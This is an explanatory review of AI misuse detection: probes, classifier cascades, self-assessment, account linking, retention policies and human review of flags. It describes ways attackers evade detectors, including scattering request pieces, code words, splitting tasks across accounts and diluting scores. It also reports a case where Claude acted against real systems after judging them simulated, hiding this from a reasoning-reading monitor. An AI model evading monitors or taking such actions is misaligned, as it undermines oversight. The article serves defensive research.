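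Simple probes did poorly on long prompts. When a probe averages its score over every token, one harmful request inside nearly a million tokens of computer code barely changes the result, and the team's simplest probe missed 99% of such attacks. Using only the highest-scoring tokens avoids this dilution, but among a million harmless tokens a few will probably score high by accident. One probe that did this caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of long harmless prompts. The team selected a probe that averages scores over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average. It missed 3% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of long harmless prompts, although it was trained only on short prompts. Training a probe on long prompts also worked, but cost 22 times as much.

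The selected probe caught 91% of short, plainly worded attacks, the same as Gemini 2.5 Flash. It did worse on attacks that took more effort. It missed 26% of attacks that built up over several turns, compared with 14% for Flash, and 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as innocent-looking stories, compared with 21% for Flash. These misses would limit the whole cascade if the probe were the first stage, because Flash would check only the traffic that the probe flags.

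The team's cascade differs a little from the one in the table. It relies on the probe alone when the probe's score is very low or very high, and sends only the uncertain cases in between to Flash. It made slightly fewer errors than Flash alone, at about one-fiftieth of the cost, but the error bars are wide and overlap.

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* describes Reflection AI's Iris Cyber Probe, which reads the activations of the company's Beam model during long agent sessions. The probe keeps a running summary of earlier tokens, so each new score reflects the session so far. For training and testing, a language model divided each session into chunks, such as one request or one action, and labelled each chunk as harmful or safe under a cybersecurity policy. These separate labels train the probe to distinguish a harmful request from the refusal that follows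 it, which a single label for the whole conversation would obscure.

The probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks, and a text monitor using the general-purpose model Kimi K3 caught 72.7%. Their thresholds let them flag at most 5% of a set of difficult harmless sessions. Running the probe on one extra graphics processor slowed Beam's text generation by only 0.6%.

The gap is probably smaller in practice, for two reasons. First, the test leaves out ambiguous chunks, on which detectors are likely to err, because the judge labels a chunk only if every plausible set of answers to a series of policy questions leads to the same verdict. Second, the probe was trained on the same kind of labels that the test used to score it, which probably gave it an advantage over Kimi K3. In a replay of earlier attacks on Beam, the probe would have cut the success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%, but a replay can't show what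 the attackers would have tried next.

### A cascade on real traffic

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version of Anthropic's cascade for blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. That version had one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. Both were trained on synthetic examples based on a written "constitution" of permitted and forbidden content. Attackers then found ways to make the input and the output each look harmless on its own. Some scattered the pieces of a question among the functions of a computer program and had the model reassemble it. Others told the model to call chemicals "food flavorings".

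The newer system evaluates each response together with its request. A probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5 scans every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a classifier trained from Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. The final score is a weighted average, with 55% of the weight on the probe and 45% on the classifier. A high probe score can therefore offset a middling classifier score, whereas in a simple cascade the second stage could clear the exchange on its own.

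In December 2025 Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on real Sonnet 4.5 traffic without letting it act. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage. The full system would have refused 0.05% of queries, or roughly 1 in 110 of those that reached the second stage. The traffic had no verified labels, but requests for help with such weapons are presumably so rare that nearly all these refusals would have been false alarms, so 0.05% is a reasonable estimate of the false-positive rate.

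The paper compares this with the 0.38% that the 2025 system refused, which makes the improvement look larger than it was. The team's later version of the older design refused only 0.073%, and an intermediate cascade without a probe refused 0.036%, less than the final system did. The clear gain was in computing power, since the final system needs 3.5% of what the older design used.

No one knows the system's recall on real traffic either, so the evidence comes from paid attackers, who spent about 1,700 hours trying to get detailed answers to eight weapons questions. Language models graded the answers. An attack counted as a serious vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The attackers made 198,000 attempts and found one serious vulnerability. Against the older design, they had found 13 in 695,000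 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 on average, and one or none about 12% of the time, so the lower count could be luck. More encouragingly, no attack worked on all eight questions, while four had against the older design.

### Specialised detectors and general models

Developers disagree about whether to train a detector for a particular kind of misuse or ask a capable general model whether a conversation is harmful. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) argues for general models. It compares specialised products such as LLM Guard and Meta's Prompt Guard with models like GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which received only a short instruction to classify a prompt as harmful or benign.

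The general models did much better. LLM Guard and Prompt Guard caught none of the plainly worded requests in some of the most dangerous categories, such as malware. Some products flagged anything that used a known jailbreak template, even a request for a hot chocolate recipe. They had apparently learned in training to recognize jailbreaks but learned very little about harm.

This is good evidence against those products, but weaker evidence against specialised detectors in general. Mariaccia and colleagues tested single messages in early 2025 and had no access to the monitors large AI companies run. Some of the products were designed to catch jailbreaks, so plain requests were arguably outside their scope. The benchmark also has only about 330 plainly worded benign prompts, too few to show that any detector's false-positive rate is below about 1%.

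Later results favour specialised detectors on the harms they were built for. The Iris probe beat Kimi K3 by 20 percentage points, and the Gemini probe matched Flash on plain attacks at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. A more capable general model was not always the better detector. Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 16% of short attacks, nearly twice as many as Flash, but it raised half as many false alarms on difficult harmless questions, so the difference may only reflect a higher threshold for flagging.

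The two sides are closer than they sound, since Anthropic's classifiers are general models with extra training, and *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* recommends them as an example to follow. A specialised detector has the advantage when its makers foresaw the harm and had realistic examples of it, while a general model should do better on kinds of misuse that were not in the training data. The usual objection to general models is cost, because having a second copy of a model check every conversation roughly doubles the computing bill. A cascade mostly removes this objection by sending the general model only a few per cent of traffic, but the general model then cannot notice unfamiliar misuse that the probe did not pass on.

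### Letting a model assess its own conversation

Anthropic has found a way to scan all traffic with a general model. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) add a hidden instruction after each of Claude's replies, asking it to assess the conversation so far. Claude states whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, and gives a one-sentence explanation. Claude does not have to read the whole conversation again because the intermediate results from processing it are still in memory. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026) that this takes less than 2% extra computing.

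At a 1% false-positive rate, self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger, separately prompted classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of those the classifier had rated high-priority. The classifier's verdicts were treated as correct, so these figures measure agreement with another model. If the classifier catches only 80% of all high-priority conversations, self-assessment catches about 75% of them, plus any it finds among those the classifier missed.

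Recall rose with model size, from about 16% for the smallest of four models to 96% for the largest, again at a 1% false-positive rate, according to 凤凰网. Anthropic also trained versions without any examples of cyberattacks or of financial fraud. Recall on the missing category hardly fell, and these versions still caught at least 80% of the fraud. This result is the best evidence so far for the general-model side of the dispute, because the detectors had not been trained on those harms.

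A model that has just agreed to help may be a poor judge of whether it should have. O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, points out that a small separate classifier may understand less, but the jailbreak that worked on the main model has not worked on the classifier. With self-assessment, the main model reads the same misleading story again.

An incident at Anthropic shows how strong this effect can be. *Confidently Incorrect* (Klain, 2026) describes an automated review of more than 140,000 transcripts, in which an AI monitor looked for cases where Claude had acted against real systems. Claude had written in its reasoning that the environment was simulated. The monitor flagged about 1% of the actions when it could read that reasoning, and about half when it saw only the commands and their results. Here the model was mistaken, not deceived by a user,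 but a user's convincing cover story could mislead a self-assessment in the same way.

Refusing and judging are partly separate abilities, so a jailbreak that gets a model to answer doesn't necessarily change what the model will say when asked directly about the conversation. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered prompts it called harmful, or refused prompts it called benign, about 30% of the time, and Mistral Large did so over 50% of the time. Anthropic also trains Claude specifically for the assessment, using examples from a stronger model. In practice, self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed, including, according to 凤凰网, a group that used Claude Code to automate romance-investment scams.

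These finds show that self-assessment adds something, but not how often a skilled attacker gets past it. When Anthropic tested self-assessment as an immediate block, attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%, so about two-thirds of the attacks that would have worked still did. 凤凰网 attributes this to the feedback that a block gives attackers. They no longer get that feedback, because the assessment now runs silently. Shared blind spots could also explain the result, and would need a different remedy. A useful test would measure recall only on conversations in which a jailbreak had succeeded and the attacker had received no feedback.

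Until someone publishes that, it seems sensible to pair self-assessment with a detector that took no part in the conversation, and to show at least one detector an agent's actions without its explanations. Two detectors with different weaknesses can also help a company estimate how much both have missed. The stronger model that provides the training examples is another source of shared error, because Claude can learn to miss the same cases it misses, and a test scored by a similar model would not reveal them.

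### False alarms at full volume

The next table applies each published false-positive rate to 100 million harmless conversations a day, counting each conversation once.

| Detector | What stood in for the truth | False-positive rate | False flags a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini probe | Experts' labels, synthetic attacks, and ordinary prompts presumed harmless | 0.7% of ordinary short prompts | 700,000 |
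| Constitutional Classifiers++ | Language models' grades of attackers' results; no labels for real traffic | about 0.05% of real queries | 50,000 |
| Self-assessment | A stronger classifier's verdicts | 1% | 1,000,000 |
| Iris Cyber Probe | A language-model judge's labels | up to 5% of difficult harmless sessions | up to 5,000,000 |

Each developer measured a different kind of traffic, so the rows should not be read as a ranking. The Iris figure comes from sessions chosen to be difficult, so the probe would presumably flag far less than 5% of ordinary requests, such as those for homework help or recipes. The self-assessment figure covers every kind of potentially harmful request, and a company could use the priority scores to pass on only the most urgent flags. Even the lowest rate would produce 50 times as many flags as people could check with 1,000 reviews a day. Constitutional Classifiers++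 can work at that rate because it blocks answers automatically, without a reviewer for each refusal. The other systems would need further stages to filter their flags before people reviewed them.

A false-positive rate measured on general traffic can also be very wrong for a particular group of users. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, when the independent tester Artificial Analysis ran its usual tests on Claude Fable 5, the safeguards sent about 8% of the tasks, mostly science questions, to a less capable model. That is 160 times the refusal rate in the December 2025 trial. The two systems differ, and Anthropic had deliberately made Fable 5's biology safeguards very broad at launch, but a working scientist would have seen a rate closer to 8%.

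General models can reach much lower flag rates when they look for one narrow kind of harm. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic later used Claude Sonnet 5 to search those chats for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, or about 9 per million. The same rate would give the illustrative service 900 flags a day, just within its reviewers' capacity. Of the flagged transcripts, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, so checking who had sent them was enough to explain most of the flags. The rate might be different for the general public, though, and it doesn't show how many dangerous conversations the search missed.

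The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Anthropic searched an even larger collection in two stages for models that had reached the open internet. If each model corresponds to one incident, that is about one incident per 120 million transcripts, far rarer than the dangerous conversations on the illustrative service.

The contractor chats had to be searched after the fact because a setting meant for internal use had turned off blocking and stopped the system from recording flagged conversations or sending them for review. No improvement in the detectors would have fixed this. According to The Next Web, Anthropic admitted that before April 2026 someone with bad intentions could probably have got a job at one of the contractors. A company should therefore count how many conversations enter the first stage each day and compare that number with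 total traffic, including traffic from staff, contractors and customers with special exemptions.

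## Combining weak evidence across conversations and accounts

A detector that judges each conversation separately misses harm that is visible only across several. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report on operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes several such cases. A buyer in Russia used Claude to get goods with military uses past European trade controls. The individual requests, for price quotes, tender documents and supplier lists, seemed mundane. A Chinese studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on its dating apps, sending about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. Its instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-play app, and no single exchange revealed the fraud.

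Other users hide the harm on purpose by splitting a task into parts that look innocent and asking for each in a separate conversation. To catch them, a monitor has to keep a record of earlier conversations and combine evidence that would be too weak by itself.

### Likelihood ratios

The *likelihood ratio* of a piece of evidence says how many times more probable that evidence is if the user is harmful than if the user is harmless:

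likelihood ratio = P(evidence given harmful) / P(evidence given harmless)

A flag's likelihood ratio is its recall divided by its false-positive rate, the r / f from the first section. If several pieces of evidence are independent, each multiplies the odds by its own likelihood ratio. Independent here means that one flag does not make the next more likely, either among harmful users or among harmless users.

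Suppose one account in a million is harmful, and each flag is ten times as likely to appear on a harmful account as on a harmless one. One flag raises the odds that an account is harmful from 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000, which is still too low to act on. Six independent flags multiply the odds by 10 six times, or by a million, which makes them even. So repeated flags from a detector far too weak to act on alone could, in principle, pick out one account in a million.

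Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. An account starts with a score of −6, each flag adds 1, and a score of 0 means even odds. The company needs to store only one number per account.

### Two ways to overcount

The calculation above leaves out the requests that the detector did not flag. Suppose it flags 10% of harmful users' requests and 1% of harmless users'. An unflagged request then has a likelihood ratio of 0.90 / 0.99, or about 0.91. One such request barely changes the odds, but 24 of them cancel a flag. If the six flags came from an account that sent 100 requests, the odds that the account is harmful are about 1 in 7,800 instead of even. Among a million harmless accounts that each sent 100 requests, more than 500 would collect six or more flags by chance.

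If innocent requests lower an account's score, attackers can send homework questions to bring it down. On a stolen account, the owner's ordinary requests can also lower the score. Anthropic's threat report describes a hacktivist who ran a month-long campaign on stolen API keys (the codes that give software access to Claude), mixing the traffic with that of the keys' owners. One remedy is to never let the score fall below its starting value, so that years of ordinary use can't offset later dangerous requests. This causes more false alarms, because each time an account's score returns to its starting value, it has another chance to climb.

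The second mistake is to treat flags as independent when they have a common cause. Imagine a million accounts, of which one belongs to an attacker and 1,000 belong to security professionals whose daily work triggers flags just as often. Six flags may distinguish these 1,001 accounts from the rest, but not the attacker from the professionals. The odds that an account with six flags belongs to the attacker are therefore no better than 1 in 1,000, and even sixty flags wouldn't improve them. If someone works in security, as the first flag suggests, the other five are to be expected.

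A company can guard against this by measuring how often real harmless accounts reach six flags, instead of multiplying six separate ratios. It also needs a different kind of evidence, such as whether the user has permission to test the system in question. Moving professionals into a verified channel helps too.

### Long sessions and the "any flag" rule

AI agents can take hundreds of steps in one session. If a detector wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless steps and the errors are independent, the chance that a harmless 500-step session has at least one flag is

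1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

A rule that treats any flag as suspicious is nearly useless here. Even if every harmful session contained a flag, the likelihood ratio would be only 1 / 0.39, or about 2.5, because 39% of harmless sessions contain one too.

Requiring three flags would cut the share of harmless sessions caught to 1.4% if the errors were independent, but they probably aren't. A session spent repairing a company's login system, for example, will contain many steps that look suspicious for the same reason. Setting the threshold on whole harmless sessions, as *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* does, is safer because the measured rate then reflects session length and the clustering of errors.

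### Keeping a score or keeping a list

A running score takes few resources to maintain, but the monitor has to judge how suspicious each request is when it arrives. Isak and Dressman (2026) argue in *Magnet* that this is the wrong approach for tasks split into parts, because nobody knows in advance which innocent-looking part will matter. By the time the other parts arrive, the monitor has discarded the content of the earlier request and kept only a low score.

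Magnet instead keeps a checklist for each account. Experts write down the components that each kind of attack requires. The monitor checks what the model produced in each session and ignores the user's stated purpose, since anyone can claim to be a student doing a project. Once a session produces a component, it stays ticked on the account's checklist. Magnet flags the account when the ticks cover a chosen share of the components of any one attack. Ordinary sessions and repeated requests don't change the ticks, so an attacker can't use them to dilute the evidence.

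Isak and Dressman compared three designs on 336 scenarios. A rival detector that compressed each user's history into a small memory performed worse when ordinary sessions surrounded the attack or when the attacker flooded the history with duplicates. These results support their case against compression, but 336 scenarios are too few to establish a low false-positive rate.

The list also has a version of the long-session problem. Ticks never disappear, so a busy, innocent account's list can only grow. A web developer may build a login page in March and a program that sends email in June, and both could be parts of a fraud. Letting ticks expire would reduce these false alarms, but it would help an attacker who is willing to wait. Magnet also depends on experts having foreseen the attack and on each attacker using only one account.

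### Summaries of summaries

A language model can preserve more of an account's history than a score or a checklist can. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) described a method Anthropic built for Claude's computer-use feature, which lets the model operate a computer by clicking and typing. A request to click a button on a website could come from someone testing the site or from a "click farm" that cheats advertisers with fake clicks, and only the overall pattern distinguishes the two.

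The method first uses a model to condense each prompt and response, which may run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, into a summary of a few hundred tokens that records what the user wanted and what happened. Hundreds of these summaries fit into a model's input at once, and the model then writes a second summary, usually covering one user, that breaks down the kinds of use, analyses possible harms and assigns a harm tier. This second summary cites particular interactions so that a reviewer can check them. The instructions describe known harms but also ask the model to report others. For example, it flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which the instructions did not mention.

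Anthropic's staff compared the first-level summaries with the originals. They judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough for deciding whether use was harmful, and 98% complete enough. These are good results, but the raters compared each summary only with its own interaction. A detail can look trivial in that interaction and matter only when combined with something from another conversation, so Isak and Dressman's objection to early decisions also applies to summaries.

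The second-level summaries are harder to check. When a reviewer agreed that one pointed to possible misuse, they then read the cited prompts and a random selection of others. Sumers and colleagues found the summaries highly reliable. This is mainly evidence about precision, because the check covered users whose summaries already suggested misuse. It doesn't show how many harmful users the summaries missed. Apart from known testers, the worst behaviour they found was a limited amount of advertising spam, so the method had not yet been tested on a serious, well-hidden operation.

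Summarising everything is also expensive. A company might summarise only accounts with high running scores, but it would then miss many of the harms that the detectors don't recognise. *Clio* (2024) describes Anthropic's companion system, which groups similar conversations to find patterns that span many users.

### How well monitors follow a split-up request

The October 2026 benchmark by Pramod and colleagues shows how much it helps to read the history within a single transcript. They ran 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents. The table gives results on split-up requests for four configurations, all using the language model Gemma 4. The last column is the share of harmful transcripts first flagged inside the harm window, when the attack was under way but not complete.

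| What the monitor judges | AUROC | Recall, with at most 10% false positives | First flag inside the harm window |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message alone | 0.90 | 78% | 33% |
| The intent of the whole conversation so far | 0.96 | 96% | 17% |
| The agent's current action, given the conversation so far | 0.95 | 94% | 43% |
| Suspicious passages that a first model has quoted from the conversation | 0.95 | 93% | 50% |

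Reading the history raised recall from 78% to as much as 96%, so combining evidence helped. The monitors were much worse at timing their flags. Even the best one placed its first flag inside the window only half the time, although the team picked the most favourable threshold within the 10% limit. Nearly all the badly timed flags came too early. The monitor with the highest recall had the worst timing of the four, largely because it also scored the user's messages and tended to flag a request just before the agent acted on it.

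Whether an early flag is a mistake depends on how it is used. It does the most damage if it automatically stops the agent. For one of the 21 early flags the team inspected, the conversation up to that point contained nothing harmful. If the flag only adds to an account's score, arriving early does little damage and may give investigators more time.

Giving a monitor history does not help if it is checking for the wrong thing. On prompt injection, the monitor that judged the conversation's overall intent had an AUROC of 0.52, about the same as guessing, while the one that judged the agent's actions had an AUROC of 0.99.

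These results probably overstate how well all the monitors perform. Gemma 4 wrote every agent reply and simulated every tool result, and the attackers did not adapt to being watched. Each test also covers only one transcript, so the benchmark cannot measure how well a monitor would follow a task that someone has spread over several accounts.

### Linking accounts

Six flags spread over six accounts leave each account at odds of 1 in 100,000. Determined users often use several accounts. According to Anthropic, one person in Bangladesh who mass-produced fake news rotated through 29 Claude accounts. To combine the evidence, a monitor has to work out which accounts belong together, for instance by finding that they share a server, a device or a payment card.

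Such a link is itself evidence. If one in ten accounts that share a payment card with a banned account is harmful, the odds for a newly linked account start at 1 to 9 instead of 1 in a million. A single flag with a likelihood ratio of 10 then raises them to slightly better than even. Without the link, reaching even odds would take six such flags.

A shared feature is stronger evidence that two accounts are connected when fewer unrelated people have it. Two accounts that log in through the same private server are probably connected, but two that use the same commercial VPN, a service that hides its customers' locations, may be unrelated. Anthropic found that two cases of Chinese state surveillance shared a VPN exit point and is using it as a lead for finding related accounts. The shared exit point seems too weak to support a firmer conclusion.

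Three cases in the threat report give an idea of what joins activity together in practice:

- A French advertising agency ran about 70 fake news websites that looked independent. It hosted them all behind a single deployment, which let investigators connect them to one Claude account. The sites had also published almost identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other, a clue that nobody could have found by reading chats alone.
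- A Chinese contractor used Claude to write government briefings about dissidents. Anthropic tied a second group of accounts to the same contractor through shared infrastructure, with high confidence, but did not publish what that infrastructure was.
- People linked to an Iranian opposition group shared no account infrastructure and showed no visible coordination. What connected them was the work itself. They used a common AI agent platform and followed the same playbook in every workspace, and at least four worked for the group's official media.

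A monitor that looked only for shared servers and cards would have missed the third network. Attackers can also remove such links deliberately. Anthropic attributes one pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba, who were copying Claude's abilities into their own models. The operators used home internet addresses, disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards, which can make each account look like a separate customer. The report covers only the most notable operations that Anthropic found, so it can't show how often linking fails.

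Linking accounts can also mislead. Of nine accounts belonging to a Russian team building software for attack drones, eight did only ordinary freelance work. Averaging the evidence over all nine would have diluted it. The opposite mistake is to assume everyone connected to a harmful account is harmful. This matters most when the link is a university network or a large employer.

Several people may share one account. Anthropic traced a grant application for research on how poxviruses evade the immune system to an account that a reseller was using to serve more than a dozen unrelated customers. Those customers exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days, and one of them produced the application in about an hour. A running score for that account would have combined requests from unrelated people. A monitor must therefore be able to separate the users of one account as well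 as link accounts together, perhaps by subject, language or writing style.

### When the data are deleted

All these methods need records of earlier activity, which conflicts with a promise AI companies have made to many business customers. Under *zero data retention*, the provider analyses prompts and responses and then discards them. Banks, hospitals and law firms want this for good reasons, but it also attracts people with something to hide. The threat report describes a platform that gave covert access to Claude to virologists in countries Anthropic does not serve, and used a zero-retention service to conceal what the virologists sent.

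Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that checking each interaction and immediately deleting it is not enough, because the most sophisticated misuse can be spread across many sessions and accounts. Anthropic therefore began keeping data for 30 days with Claude Fable 5. The change took effect on June 9, 2026, and affected organisations with zero-retention arrangements, since Anthropic already kept consumer users' conversations.

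Thirty days is short for some of these harms. Someone who makes one telling request a week leaves about four in the window, and four flags, each with a likelihood ratio of 10, raise the odds from 1 in a million to only 1 in 100. A company could keep the running score after deleting the text, if its contracts allow that. But then nobody could check whether the early flags were mistakes, or reread an old request in light of a new one.

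Many regulated customers could not accept even 30 days of data retention. In September 2026 Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets customers keep records of activity in their own cloud storage, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, or stolen login details. They send any flags to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to read the conversations. The scheme entered public beta in November (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*). Until it was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable with zero retention, and presumably did not monitor their traffic in this way.

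OpenAI is developing a similar system, Private Safety Processing. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), it looks for patterns across related interactions and sends OpenAI a narrowly defined safety signal without the underlying text. Unlike with the earlier system, the provider at least learns that something is wrong.

Sending flags to the customer works well when the customer is the victim. A bank's security team can quickly find out whether an employee had permission to run a test or whether someone has stolen a key, and Anthropic often could not. But Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer now has to staff the queue of alerts, and a small firm may not have anyone to read it.

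The arrangement is weaker against an operation that spans several customers, because each would see only its own part. Anthropic has not explained whether its systems can combine evidence held in different customers' storage. The arrangement fails completely if the customer is taking part in the misuse. If the virologists' platform had been enrolled, the alerts would have gone to the people who built the platform to avoid detection. Anthropic therefore has to vet customers carefully before it lets them review their own flags.

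## Human review of flags and decisions to act

After the automatic stages, people decide what to do about the remaining accounts. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes this process for threats of violence. A trained reviewer reads the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and any relevant earlier behaviour, then dismisses the flag, finds a violation or sends the case on for closer review. A violation can lead to a ban, which the user can appeal. A few cases get a deeper investigation that rates the risk against structured criteria, and OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to others.

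Reviewers can read the flags in the wrong order or overlook the harm in a conversation they are reading. Even when they see the harm, they can choose the wrong response.

### Which flags to read first

The obvious queue puts the highest risk scores at the top. But a risk score estimates only how likely a flag is to be real, and leaves out how bad the harm would be and whether anyone can still prevent it. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, propose a ranking that includes both. Adapted to misuse, it is

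value of a review = p × s × a / t

where p is the probability that the flag is real, s the severity of the harm, a the share of that harm which action can still prevent, and t the time the review takes. This is the earlier cost rule with a added, because catching a crime that has already happened averts much less harm.

The next table shows four invented flags. Severity is measured in multiples of the harm done by ordinary advertising spam.

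| Flag | Chance it is real | Severity | Share still preventable | Minutes to review | Harm averted per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising spam | 95% | 1 | 100% | 5 | 0.19 |
| Phishing emails, sent last month | 90% | 10 | 5% | 10 | 0.045 |
| Break-in by an AI agent, under way | 30% | 100 | 80% | 20 | 1.2 |
| Three weeks of questions about nerve agents | 2% | 10,000 | 50% | 40 | 2.5 |

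The flags are in order of risk score. A reviewer with one hour who follows that order will deal with the spam, the phishing and the break-in, which averts about 25 units of expected harm, but will run out of time for the nerve agent account. Ranking by value puts the nerve agent account and the break-in first. Reviewing those two takes exactly an hour and averts 124 units of expected harm. The inputs are rough guesses, but large errors in them may not change which two flags come first. If the chance that the nerve agent account is dangerous were only 0.2%, the account would rank below the break-in but still above the spam and the phishing.

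The formula does not include the harm that delay can cause. The break-in may be over in 40 minutes, while an account that has been active for three weeks will probably change little in 20 minutes. If there is time to review both, the reviewer should open the break-in first.

Park and colleagues tested their ranking on 720 answers to questions about financial tables and scientific claims. Half the answers contained planted errors, and there was time to check only 144. Nearly all the checks went to wrong answers whether the answers were ranked by risk or by value, but ranking by value reached about 102 errors that could be fixed from the available evidence, compared with about 43 for ranking by risk. The test was a simulation without human reviewers and did not involve misuse, so it supports the general idea but not any particular weights.

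In the test, ranking by value also left more of the severe errors unchecked, because many of them were hard to fix, and one type of error got no checks. A monitor could likewise leave a whole class of serious harm unchecked if its designers assumed that little could be done about it. Reserving some reviewers for each severity tier would prevent that.

### Why people miss rare cases

People searching for something rare often fail to see it when it appears. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*. In the best-known experiments, which Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner published in 2005, volunteers did an artificial baggage-screening task. When the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, the share of targets they missed rose about fourfold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*.

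Later studies found the effect in trained radiologists and airport security officers too. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in 10% of images or fewer. It also cites miss rates of up to 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners at work. Rarity can't fully explain the last two figures, since a real tumour or a hidden weapon may be harder to see than a laboratory target.

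*Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes how, when targets are rare, people look at fewer objects in each image, answer "nothing there" sooner, and need stronger evidence before they report a target. They therefore raise fewer false alarms, so a reviewer who misses many targets can look careful and efficient. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people searching for targets that were present in either 10% or 50% of trials, and attributed most of the misses to lapses of attention.

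Many airports respond by using software to insert pre-recorded images of weapons or bombs into the X-ray images of real luggage. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* describes this technique, called *threat image projection*. Screeners see threats more often and learn promptly whether they caught them, feedback they almost never get from real luggage. The airport also gets a record of how well each screener performs.

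None of these experiments involved reading. A transcript takes minutes to judge, and the hard part is often working out what the user intends rather than spotting an object. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that a medical image stays on the screen until the expert moves on. A transcript does too, and in this respect reviewing is closer to baggage screening than to older experiments on watchkeeping, where the signal appeared briefly and vanished. The exact miss rates probably don't carry over to transcript review, but the habits of skimming and dismissing too readily plausibly do.

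Reviewers are affected by the share of real cases in their queue, which can be far higher than the share in all traffic. On the illustrative service, a good cascade produced a queue in which 29% of conversations were dangerous, and at that level rarity should do little to reduce reviewers' accuracy. When the detectors tended to make the same mistakes, the figure was about 4%. A single detector that wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 conversations produced a queue in which under 1% were dangerous, about as rare as the targets in the hardest of the baggage experiments. Low precision therefore wastes reviewers' time and probably also makes them miss more of the real cases they open.

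### Keeping reviewers alert

The airport remedy of planting known threats is easy to copy in flag review. If a reviewer gets 100 flags a day and one is real, adding ten known harmful cases raises the share of harmful items from 1% to 10%, for 10% more reading. The known cases have to look like the rest of the queue, so old confirmed cases with the identifying details changed would work better than invented ones. Software must remove them before anyone acts on the reviewer's verdicts. Reviewers' results on these cases also help estimate the monitor's recall.

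The evidence for this remedy is mixed. Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven ways of reducing the effect, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback on each answer worked, and they also raised the number of false alarms. False alarms matter less in transcript review, provided that a suspicious first reading leads only to a second reading. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases caught no more targets than screening the images twice, so a company short of reviewers has to compare the two methods.

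In *blind double review*, two people read the same conversation and neither knows the other's verdict. If each misses 30% of harmful cases and their misses are independent, both will miss only 9%. Real misses won't be fully independent, because some conversations are hard for everyone, but lapses of attention should overlap less than errors of judgement. Keeping the readers apart seems important, since having two people search together was among the remedies that failed. The illustrative service has enough review capacity for this, because its cascade sends reviewers 281 conversations a day and reading each twice takes 562 of the 1,000 available reviews.

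The company also needs a rule for when two readers disagree. If it escalates a case when either reader is suspicious, it will miss fewer real cases. For a ban or a report to the police, where a mistake hurts someone, it is safer to require both readers to agree and to let a senior investigator decide the cases where they don't.

Rotating reviewers has less direct support. If wandering attention causes most misses, shorter shifts and regular moves between queues should help. But an investigator who has followed an account for weeks knows things a replacement will not, so rotation suits first readings better than long investigations. Incentives may matter too. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people detected rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards for different targets were unequal, although prevalence had a stronger effect than reward. A company that judges reviewers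 by how many flags they close rewards them for dismissing flags quickly.

### What ban counts leave out

Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it bans. The figures below come from the July 2026 edition of its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) and the January edition, except the last two rows, which are calculated from the other rows.

| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
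| Accounts banned | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned on appeal | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Appeals per 100 bans | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 3.3% | 10.6% |

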